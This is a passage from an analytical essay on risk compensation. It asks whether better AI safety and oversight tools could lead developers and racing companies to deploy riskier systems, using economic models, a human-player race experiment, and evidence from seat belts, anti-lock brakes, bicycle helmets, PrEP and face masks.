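With a ceiling of 3 and a k of 1, this gives the 47% in the table. With a ceiling of 0.1, it gives 91%. Safety work can therefore cause a large rise in risk only if the system offers a gain large compared with k. Most products don't offer such a gain, but many people in the AI industry believe theirs eventually will.

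The economist Charles I. Jones studied how much danger people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption. But they would choose not to use AI if its risk were twice as high, according to an article by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

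When the technology is half as dangerous, people go from accepting no chance of extinction to accepting a one-in-three chance, which is an example of risk compensation.

Trammell's formula reproduces these figures. With logarithmic utility, C is the natural logarithm of the rise in consumption, and k is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary for non-economists of Jones's work, puts that value at about 6 for the United States, based on surveys. If S = 10, the best choice is C = 10 − 6 = 4. Consumption then rises by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−4/10), or 33%. Doubling the danger halves S to 5, which is below k, so the best choice is C = 0.

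Jones finds that people would accept much less risk if extra consumption loses its value faster. In the standard formula, a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 means that utility has an upper limit. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. Nobody with such preferences would accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however rich they would become. Safety work could still lead them to accept some risk where they would otherwise accept none, but the increase would be much smaller.

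Jones's figures describe what would be best for people in general. A company may be bolder, because its owners can lose no more than their stake in it, while their possible profits have no obvious limit. It may also be more cautious, if an accident well short of extinction would destroy it. Applying the model to a real developer therefore requires knowing what its leaders think they could gain and lose, since the public's preferences are a poor guide.

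### Which systems the tool makes safer

Trammell's results also depend on the formula for survival. In that formula, doubling S lets the developer double C at the same level of risk, so safety work acts exactly like a price cut. Safety work also acts like a price cut in several other formulas, such as P = 1 − C²/S. With that formula, k = 0 and no ceiling, the developer again holds the probability of survival constant, but at two-thirds instead of 37%.

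Trammell gives P = S/(C + S) as another formula for which the results hold. With this formula, once S exceeds k, each extra unit of capability is worth its risk, however much the developer already has. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the developer jumps from zero capability to the ceiling when S passes 1, and survival drops from 100% to 25%. Further safety work then raises survival, to 40% at S = 2 and 57% at S = 4. Under both formulas survival falls and then recovers, but the recovery begins at a different level of safety work.

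A model built for another purpose produces the same pattern. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how deeply to build AI into its operations and how much to spend defending against hackers. The company can reduce the damage a successful attack would do through better containment, such as limiting the data and systems that the AI can reach. Choi proves that better containment always leads the company to deploy more AI.

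The effect on expected losses is easy to calculate from Choi's formulas, though Choi doesn't emphasise it. If the AI's capability and the company's readiness to use it are both 1, cutting the damage measure from 1.5 to 1 raises the expected loss from 0.67 to 1.0, because the company almost doubles its deployment and stops spending on defence. Cutting the measure to 0.25 lowers the expected loss to 0.44, even though deployment more than triples from its original level. As in Trammell's example, a moderate improvement makes things worse but a large one doesn't. Choi treats the extra deployment as a benefit, which it is for a company that bears its own losses.

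Other tools may make some systems safer without affecting others. Suppose a developer with k = 1 can choose a moderate system with C = 1, which has a 61% chance of being safe, or a powerful one with C = 3, which has a 22% chance. It prefers the moderate system, whose expected payoff is 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the powerful one. If a tool raises only the moderate system's chance, to 90%, the developer still chooses that system, and the chance that its system is safe rises from 61% to 90%. But the developer switches to the powerful system if the tool instead raises that system's chance to 47%, so the chance that its system is safe falls from 61% to 47%.

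Trammell gives a reason to expect many tools of the second kind. A system with no risk can't be made safer, so the benefit of any safety work is zero at C = 0 and must grow as C rises, at least at first. The prediction depends on whether the benefit keeps growing beyond the system the developer would have deployed without the tool.

Nobody knows the value of S for any real tool. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe per month. Developers can therefore use the model to learn what to look for, but not to determine which side of the U they are on.

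The model also assumes that the developer can avoid all risk by deploying nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question this common assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If the world already contains dangerous technology, faster progress may lower the total risk by producing protective inventions sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The 100% at the top of the table would then be too high, and some of the extra deployment that a tool encourages might reduce danger from other sources. This is a good reason to count those other dangers, but a developer would need to show that its own system reduces them before counting that reduction in its favor.

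### How long the developer takes to respond

The developer in the model chooses C after the safety work is complete. If it had already fixed its plans, the safety work would simply lower the risk. Real companies fall between these two cases, because they often revise their plans but need months to train a new model or redesign a product. Until the developer responds, the tool gives its full benefit.

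The value of this delay depends on the kind of risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a system in use, which grows each month, from the risk of moving to a more capable system, which comes with the move however slowly the developer makes it. Trammell's formula combines the two.

Suppose a system has a 1% risk of catastrophe each month. A new tool halves that risk, and the developer changes nothing else for a year. The chance of a catastrophe in that year falls from about 11% to 6%. The developer then moves to a stronger system with a monthly risk of 1.5%, but without the tool it would have kept the old system at 1%. The extra half a percentage point each month cancels the first year's reduction by the end of the second year, and after that the tool has increased the total risk. If the move itself carried a one-off risk of 3%, the reduction would be cancelled about six months after the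 move.

A lag before the developer responds can still be valuable if people use the time to make the next system safer or if a better tool arrives in the meantime. But it makes the tool's effect on deployment harder to see. As Trammell says, a researcher who sees no change in deployment a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect.

### Whether the developer is holding back

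The most important objection to applying the model to AI came from a reader of Trammell's article. Risk compensation can happen only if a developer was holding back to begin with. The reader doubted that AI developers were holding back much, and thought they might never do so. A developer that is already going as far as it can is on the right-hand side of the U, where safety work simply lowers risk.

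The objection follows from the model. Trammell illustrates the condition with heroin, which is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol but has far fewer users because its danger deters so many people. If someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people than either drug does now.

Trammell largely accepted the objection as a description of AI in 2024, when the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but expected restraint to grow. Developers who could build systems with enormous benefits and a serious chance of disaster would have much stronger reasons both to want more capability and to hold back from it. At least one developer has since shown some restraint. In April 2026, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only a restricted release, to learn about the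 risks before deploying it more widely.

A developer's restraint makes risk compensation possible, but the effect may still be small. The developer may be holding back because of a fixed rule, a legal limit or a shortage of computing power, and a better oversight tool would relax none of these by itself. The model applies only to restraint that comes from weighing risk against benefit, which a lower risk would therefore remove. An evaluator can estimate how much restraint is of this kind by asking the people who approve deployments, before the tool arrives, which projects they have rejected or delayed on safety grounds and how much safer each would have to be for them to approve it. If several projects fell just short of approval, a moderate improvement in safety is likely to lead the developer to go ahead with them.

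The same reader also thought that much technical safety work both makes systems safer and helps people agree on how dangerous they are. That agreement would matter most where one unusually optimistic developer might go ahead while the others waited.

In a reply in *All of trammell's Comments + Replies*, Trammell wrote that the model wasn't specific enough to show how large the effect is for any particular technology, and that for AI it wasn't obvious "one way or the other whether it's a big deal". Trammell guessed that compensation is usually only partial, because most measured safety improvements do seem to help and because people take time to respond.

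## Allow for competitors

The developer in Trammell's model stops adding capability once it has nearly everything it wants. A developer with rivals may never reach that point, because it wants to stay ahead of companies that are also making their systems more capable. Those companies may get the same oversight tool and respond to it in the same way.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a working paper on this kind of race. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager, turned the paper's model into a web app. In the model, each company picks a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided there is no disaster.

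A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so every level of performance becomes safer. If the companies kept their performance the same, they would keep the whole safety gain. But, as in Trammell's model, extra performance now reduces safety by less, and each company has a reason to move along the new curve towards higher performance because doing so makes it more likely to beat its rivals.

A simplified version shows how the gain can disappear. Suppose two companies compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system is safe with probability exp(−d × performance), where d is the danger per unit of performance. Each company cares only about winning without a disaster. If d is 0.5, both choose a performance of 1, and the winner's system has a 61% chance of being safe.

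A breakthrough then halves d to 0.25. If both companies stayed at a performance of 1, the chance of safety would rise to 78%, and each company would have a 39% chance of winning safely. But if one stays at 1, the other can raise its chance of winning safely to 41% by increasing its performance to 1.56. The first company then has a reason to catch up, and both end up at 2. The companies are again equally likely to win, and the winner's system again has a 61% chance of being safe. The offset is 100%, and neither company is more likely to win safely than before the breakthrough.

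Rivalry causes the whole loss in this example. A company with no rival would win at any level of performance, so it would choose a very low level and take almost no risk.

If only one company gets the breakthrough, the other can become more dangerous. The company with the tool raises its performance from 1 to about 1.66. Its rival raises its performance from 1 to 1.17 to limit the fall in its chance of winning. Because the rival's technology is no safer than before, its system's chance of being safe falls from 61% to 56%. The chance that the winner's system is safe rises only from 61% to 62%, when it would have risen to 69% if neither company had raised its performance.

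### Why small improvements may achieve nothing

Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for the level of performance beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. It works like the ceiling in Trammell's model, so once companies reach it, safety improvements lower risk.

Suppose the boundary in the example is a performance of 3. Until d falls to about 0.17, a third of its original value, the two companies respond to every reduction by raising their performance, and safety stays at 61%. After that, safety rises to 74% when d is 0.1 and to 86% when d is 0.05. A company that tested the tool halfway through these reductions would see no improvement in safety, even though the same line of research would eventually produce one.

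Fiercer competition brings companies to the boundary sooner. With five companies in the example instead of two, all five are already at the boundary when d is 0.25, and the winner's system has only a 47% chance of being safe. Cutting d to 0.2 raises that chance to 55%. With two companies, the same cut leaves it at 61%. Fiercer competition therefore makes the race more dangerous but preserves more of the tool's benefit. Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion about companies that care little about safety, since they are likely to be at the boundary already.

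A safety method may also move the boundary if it makes more capable systems easier to build, as RLHF arguably did. Companies at the boundary can then compensate a little, though probably less than companies far from it.

Risk can increase overall in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This would require a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula for determining who wins. Many oversight tools would fail the first condition, since they work on today's systems but may not work on much stronger ones.

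### When a small improvement changes the decision

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, three of the same researchers, found a net increase more easily in another model. In their 2022 draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states race to deploy a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. If it knows enough, it can instead deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Both states learn over time, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

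A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, an amount Stafford and colleagues call "enmity" because losing to a bitter enemy is worse than losing to a friend. They assume that the two states settle on the safest behaviour that neither would want to depart from.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. The settings of that example give the following results:

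| Risk from deploying the most capable version once | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the cautious version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the cautious version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most capable version from the start. | 17% |
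| 6% | Both deploy the most capable version from the start. | 6% |

Cutting the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% roughly quadruples the overall risk. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 22%, when both states waited because they feared the technology.

The two models disagree mainly because the states have only a few options. When performance can vary continuously, a small improvement leads to a small increase in performance. When the choice is between waiting and deploying, a small improvement can change the decision. AI companies can add customers gradually, but releasing a model at all, or letting an agent act without human approval, is closer to a yes-or-no decision. A net increase in risk is therefore most plausible when a company is close to taking one of those steps.

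The states in the table also lose a lot by not waiting, because the technology would eventually have become perfectly safe. Stafford and colleagues tested a version with no perfectly safe level and still found that overall risk could rise as the technology became safer. This was also true with more than two racers.

More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. But it makes a safety improvement more likely to reduce the overall risk, because bitter enemies are already deploying their most capable versions. Friendlier rivals are more likely to be holding back, so it takes a larger improvement to lower the overall risk. Enmity between companies depends on how much second place is worth to them. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost may behave like a hostile state, while one with a secure business elsewhere can wait.

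Narrowing the gap between leader and laggard can raise or lower the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current knowledge, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up then makes it safer, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should generally help laggards or hold them back, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

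### Lower danger and faster safety research

An oversight tool may make an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster, or it may help researchers learn faster how to make systems safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that these two improvements have opposite effects on a race between two companies.

In the model, safety research can handle two companies' systems up to a certain level of capability, and this threshold rises steadily. If either company exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies can race as fast as possible or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

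Suppose the danger is the same anywhere above the threshold and safety research advances half as fast as the companies can. Suppose also that a company's own progress raises its profits by twice the percentage that equal progress by its rival lowers them. If the disaster rate is 1.2 on the model's scale, the companies can sustain pacing but not constant racing. If a tool cuts the rate to 0.6, they can sustain either. At 0.4 they can sustain only racing, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did. The tool has then moved them from a path with no risk of disaster to one with a constant risk.

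If safety research instead speeds up to three-quarters of the companies' maximum speed, pacing becomes possible again at a rate of 0.4. This is because a company that races pulls ahead of its pacing rival more slowly, so it gains less from racing.

A monitor that stops a misbehaving system before it does damage mainly lowers the danger of going above the threshold, while a method for finding out why systems misbehave may do more to raise the threshold. Many tools do both, so funders can't use the model to classify tools in advance, but it gives them a reason to ask which effect is larger.

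When both racing and pacing are possible, the outcome depends partly on what each company expects the other to do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model by the same economists, companies that have little trust in each other always race until disaster, while companies that have a lot of trust are very unlikely to do so.

### The number of companies and their resources

Companies also have to choose how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, putting resources into speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic.

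As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Dividing the same total resources among more companies therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

Giving each company more resources also always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the danger depends on market size. Below a critical size, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway, and extra resources increase the danger. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

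The model doesn't include oversight tools, but a tool that makes safety checks easier frees staff and computing power, which is partly like having more resources. Companies may use what is freed for further checks when there are only a few of them, but in a crowded race they are more likely to use it to move faster. An outsider who wants to predict their response would therefore need to find out how they would use the freed staff and computing power.

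*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much safety work can reduce risk while a race continues. In its main scenario, three companies race at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers this to 53.6%. If the companies instead follow a common pace chosen for their joint benefit, the chance falls to 4.1%.

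The race is so fast because each company wants to arrive first and bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. Gan attributes about 65% of the excess risk to the desire to arrive first, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that safety work can help a good deal and still leave most of the danger.

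### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that competitors weigh risks and rewards carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

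In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

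Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. From the second round onwards, players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The differences between the 10% group and the other two are just significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that also accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Nationality may matter, since 69% of the 10% group came from South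 Africa but only 23% of the 60% group did.

The change in behaviour is small given how much the risk affected expected earnings. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about 109 units when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 12 when it was 90%. Choosing Safe throughout would have earned about 59 in either case.

The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions failed. The most consistent result was that a player was much more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the simpler analyses, the odds more than doubled.

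The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round when both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was only just significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first choice in the game. A simpler analysis that didn't separate players by their previous moves pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on everything earlier in the game, so these patterns don't prove that one move caused the next.

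### If people respond weakly to risk

If people hardly change their behaviour when the risk changes, they will hardly compensate for a better oversight tool. In the experiment, when the maximum setback risk was 90%, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time, which gave a winner a risk of about 51%. Had they behaved the same way with a maximum of 10%, the risk would have been 5.6%. They chose Unsafe more often, so it was 6.4%. By this rough estimate, their change in behaviour offset only about 2% of the expected reduction in risk.

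One theoretical model supports the same conclusion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, so the size of the risk cancels out when each decides when to deploy. A greater danger therefore doesn't slow the race, and by the same reasoning, a tool that reduced the danger wouldn't lead to faster deployment that offset its benefit.

But players in the experiment still chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90%. When developers respond weakly to risk, a tool that lowers it won't make them much bolder, which protects the tool's benefit. But it also means that danger alone won't make competitors careful. If companies copy one another, as the players seemed to, a company that uses a good monitor to justify a bolder release may lead rivals without one to take similar risks.

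The experiment can't show how much of the danger came from competition, because every player had an opponent. A group playing alone for the same rewards would have provided a comparison. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI accident may harm many people outside the company.

The 2% is probably too low for a real developer. Players who already chose Unsafe in most rounds could take little more risk, and when the risk fell, they had no option faster than 1.5 steps. A developer with a better oversight tool can choose a more powerful model or give it more freedom. Evaluators who ask a developer's decision-makers which projects they would approve at a lower risk should also ask which they would approve if a rival went first. If the second list is much longer, a better tool will probably change their decisions less than a competitor's next release will.

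## Compare the prediction with how people respond to safety measures

Researchers have studied risk compensation on roads and in clinics for half a century, so there is far more evidence about drivers, cyclists and patients than about AI developers. Much of this evidence is weaker than you would expect from how often it is cited. But the better studies give some idea of how much of a safety measure's benefit riskier behavior tends to offset, and when to expect a large offset.

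### Peltzman's study of car-safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such features.

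To check this, Sam Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young drivers. Peltzman then projected the death rate for the years after the rules and found that the actual rate was no lower than projected. A chapter in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which would mean an offset of about 100%.

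Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the proposed mechanism, in which drivers have a demand for risk, so extra deaths among people outside the car cancel out the lives that safety rules save inside it. Peltzman's figures over time fitted this pattern, but the comparison between states did not. Peltzman also thought that people would have bought some of the safety features without the rules, and that part of the missing benefit is closer to a crowding out of these voluntary purchases than to reckless driving.

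The projection was the weak point. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Another reanalysis found many errors, and the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the rules had done much to reduce deaths, with little or no sign of an offset.

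The claim of a complete offset has therefore not held up. In a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) claimed only that the evidence was consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". That may well be true, but it does not imply an increase large enough to cancel the whole benefit.

### Seat belts

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compare estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. The estimates are 40% to 60% in crash tests and studies of people in crashes, but around 10% in studies of whole states.

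If belts should cut deaths by 45% but cut them by only 10%, 78% of the expected benefit is missing. Riskier driving can't explain all of that gap, because some of it would arise even if nobody drove differently. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that these studies measure different things. Careful drivers are more likely to buckle up, and they would have had fewer fatal crashes anyway. Police reports also leave out drivers who avoided a crash, so a study based on them can't show whether belted drivers crash more often.

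Maheshri and Winston favour the lower figure, partly because US belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 45% and nothing else had changed, deaths should have fallen by about 14%. But Americans drove nearly a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by roughly a sixth. Deaths may therefore have fallen less than expected because people drove more, not because they drove more recklessly.

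Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) avoided several of these problems by using the different dates at which US states introduced seat-belt laws. They looked at deaths among people outside the car, whom belts can't protect. If belted drivers had become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Cohen and Einav found no evidence that belt use significantly changed how people drove, and concluded that the laws saved lives overall. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) added 22 years of data and used a newer statistical method. According to Maheshri and Winston, their results were consistent with the earlier study. Statewide figures can't rule out riskier driving by a small group, such as teenagers.

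When the Canadian province of Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%. It hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. Researchers compared driving in the two provinces, measuring speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights, and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed similarly in both, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways. A 1994 study of habitual wearers and non-wearers, however, concluded that people drove faster and less carefully when belted.

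### Taxi drivers and racing drivers

The best evidence for a full offset comes from a taxi fleet in Munich. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, and the rest were otherwise identical. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often. According to Damn Interesting's *The Balance of Risk*, their drivers braked more sharply, turned more tightly and drove faster. If the brakes would have prevented some crashes had the drivers not changed how they drove, the riskier driving offset all of that benefit and perhaps a little more.

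A small difference within one fleet could be due to chance, so the study is poor evidence for an offset above 100%. It is better evidence that the brakes brought no large net gain. The drivers were also unusual because they knew their cabs very well and earned more by finishing each trip sooner.

Results for ordinary drivers vary. In a 2006 study by Maheshri, Winston and Fred Mannering, riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. A 2004 study found that anti-lock brakes cut crashes between vehicles by 18% but raised the risk of running off the road by 35%. More recently, Maheshri and Winston studied driver-assistance systems that carmakers added at different times to otherwise identical cars. They conclude that even low levels of automation can reduce crashes and deaths.

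The clearest signs of a large response come from car racing. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, and found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) found evidence of the same response after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint.

These drivers compete for prize money close to the limit of control, so they can use almost any added safety to drive faster or overtake more boldly. But even if they drive much more aggressively, this may offset only a small part of the reduction in deaths. NASCAR introduced the restraint rule in 2001, and no driver died in a race in its top series in the two decades that followed. Softer barriers and stronger cars also helped. A study that counts only crashes would miss this improvement, because deaths can fall even when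 crashes rise.

### The dispute over bicycle helmets

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched five research databases for evidence on whether helmets make cyclists ride more dangerously, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. Of the 23 studies they found with relevant data, 18 did not support the argument, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

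This tally makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash data, and only three measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. If careful people are more likely to wear helmets, they may still look safer than cyclists without helmets, even if wearing one makes them a little bolder. The three studies that measured a change deserve much more weight, and none of them supported compensation either.

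Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), had people wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. Participants then inflated an on-screen balloon that gained value until it burst. The helmet group scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on risk-taking in this task and 0.73 higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire.

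Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, point out that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and fitted the headgear themselves, so they may have unintentionally influenced the participants. They also note that the helmet had its larger effect on a questionnaire designed to measure a stable personality trait, which is odd. In any case, a helmet doesn't make a balloon game safer, so the participants had no added safety to offset by taking more risks.

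Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, repeated the experiment with 40 people and a different gambling game. Helmet wearers made no riskier choices overall and scored no higher for thrill-seeking, but their brain recordings showed less of a signal that the researchers link to cognitive control. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original balloon result, so the failure to replicate that result is also weak evidence.

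A larger trial in Bordeaux seemed to show compensation among men. Researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people and randomly chose who would get a free helmet, a brochure about helmets, both or neither. Street cameras later recorded helmeted men riding at 19.2 km/h and other men at 16.8 km/h, though helmets appeared in only 3.8% of all observations. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, explain that this doesn't establish compensation, because the cyclists still chose when to wear a helmet and nobody had measured their speed beforehand. Men may have worn helmets for longer and faster rides.

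Comparing everyone who received a free helmet with everyone who didn't would have preserved the benefit of random assignment, but it would probably have shown no difference because so few people wore helmets. Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the trial, and 15 of them still treated it as evidence of compensation.

Igor Radun is an author of both critiques and the systematic review, so the three judgements are not independent, although the flaws are easy to check. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, is less certain about whether changes in behaviour raise or lower injuries, and leaves the question open. It concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any behavioural effects.

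### HIV prevention drugs and face masks

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In a placebo trial, participants don't know whether they are protected, so they have little reason to take more risks. The PROUD trial in England, where participants knew whether they were getting PrEP, randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start it either immediately or a year later. The rate of new HIV infections was 1.2 per 100 person-years in the immediate group and 9.0 in the deferred group, a reduction of 86%. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups.

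Since the men knew they were taking the drug, the 86% figure already includes the effect of any change in their behaviour. However, they were already at very high risk when they joined, so they may have had little room to take more risks.

Michael Traeger and colleagues pooled 17 studies of PrEP in 2018. Most reported an increase in sex without condoms, and rectal chlamydia was more common among people taking the drug. Clinics test PrEP users regularly, which may explain some of the extra infections, but some users probably did take more risks. They seem to have kept most of the protection against HIV while exposing themselves to infections that the drug doesn't prevent. Something similar could happen if an AI developer used a system more widely because a critique model caught its security bugs, but the critique model missed the system's other faults.

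*Give PrEP a chance* (2019) rejects risk compensation as a way of thinking about PrEP, partly because Peltzman's original result was wrong, but a flawed first study doesn't refute better evidence gathered later. The paper also distinguishes compensation from disinhibition, in which people stop caring about a risk, as when they are drunk. This distinction is useful because people who are compensating still weigh the risk, so they should become careful again if they learn that the protection is weaker than they thought.

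Face masks are a rare case where researchers compared how much people's behavior changed with how much protection the measure gave. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this cancelled out at most part of the mask's benefit. But an earlier study, described in Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, found that people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it kept further away from others. The article suggests that having a choice made them more careful, though careful people may have been more likely to choose a mask.

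### How much of the gain people give back

In the better-controlled studies, the most common result is an offset too small to detect. This was true of the Newfoundland drivers, the state seat-belt laws, the three strongest helmet studies and the PROUD trial. Where researchers do find compensation, it generally offsets less than half of the direct benefit. The Munich taxi study and the 2006 study of airbags and brakes suggest a full offset, and no study here reliably shows a larger one. Trammell's prediction that safety work can raise total risk is therefore possible in theory, but these studies of individual behaviour provide little support for it.

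A study may fail to detect an offset that is well above zero, and an average can hide a strong response by a few people. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) warns that not everyone affected by a safety measure will compensate. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a 2023 Israeli study, also reviews earlier research on helmets and vehicle safety systems and finds mixed results for both.

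The theory that people have target levels of risk can also be too flexible. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, cites an objection by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik that the theory's supporters can say the target held steady if accidents stay the same after a safety measure, or that it fell if accidents fall. An evaluator of an oversight tool can avoid this problem by writing down the expected change in deployment before developers get the tool.

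### Why slow adaptation is hard to see

Some studies may have found no change in behavior because they ended too soon. People need time to learn that they are safer, and the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) includes this delay in its account of how people adjust to a changed accident rate.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967 suggests how long this adjustment can take. The roads suddenly felt more dangerous, and drivers apparently took more care. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal within six weeks, but deaths took about two years to return to normal, so the measured length of the adjustment depended heavily on the figure used.

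One of the helmet experiments, in Norway, also fits slow adaptation. Regular helmet users rode more slowly when they took their helmets off, while people unused to helmets rode at the same speed either way. We would expect this if adaptation took months, because new wearers would show no change on the first day, while long-standing wearers would have come to rely on the helmet. As Esmaeilikia and colleagues point out, though, slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people speed up after adopting one.

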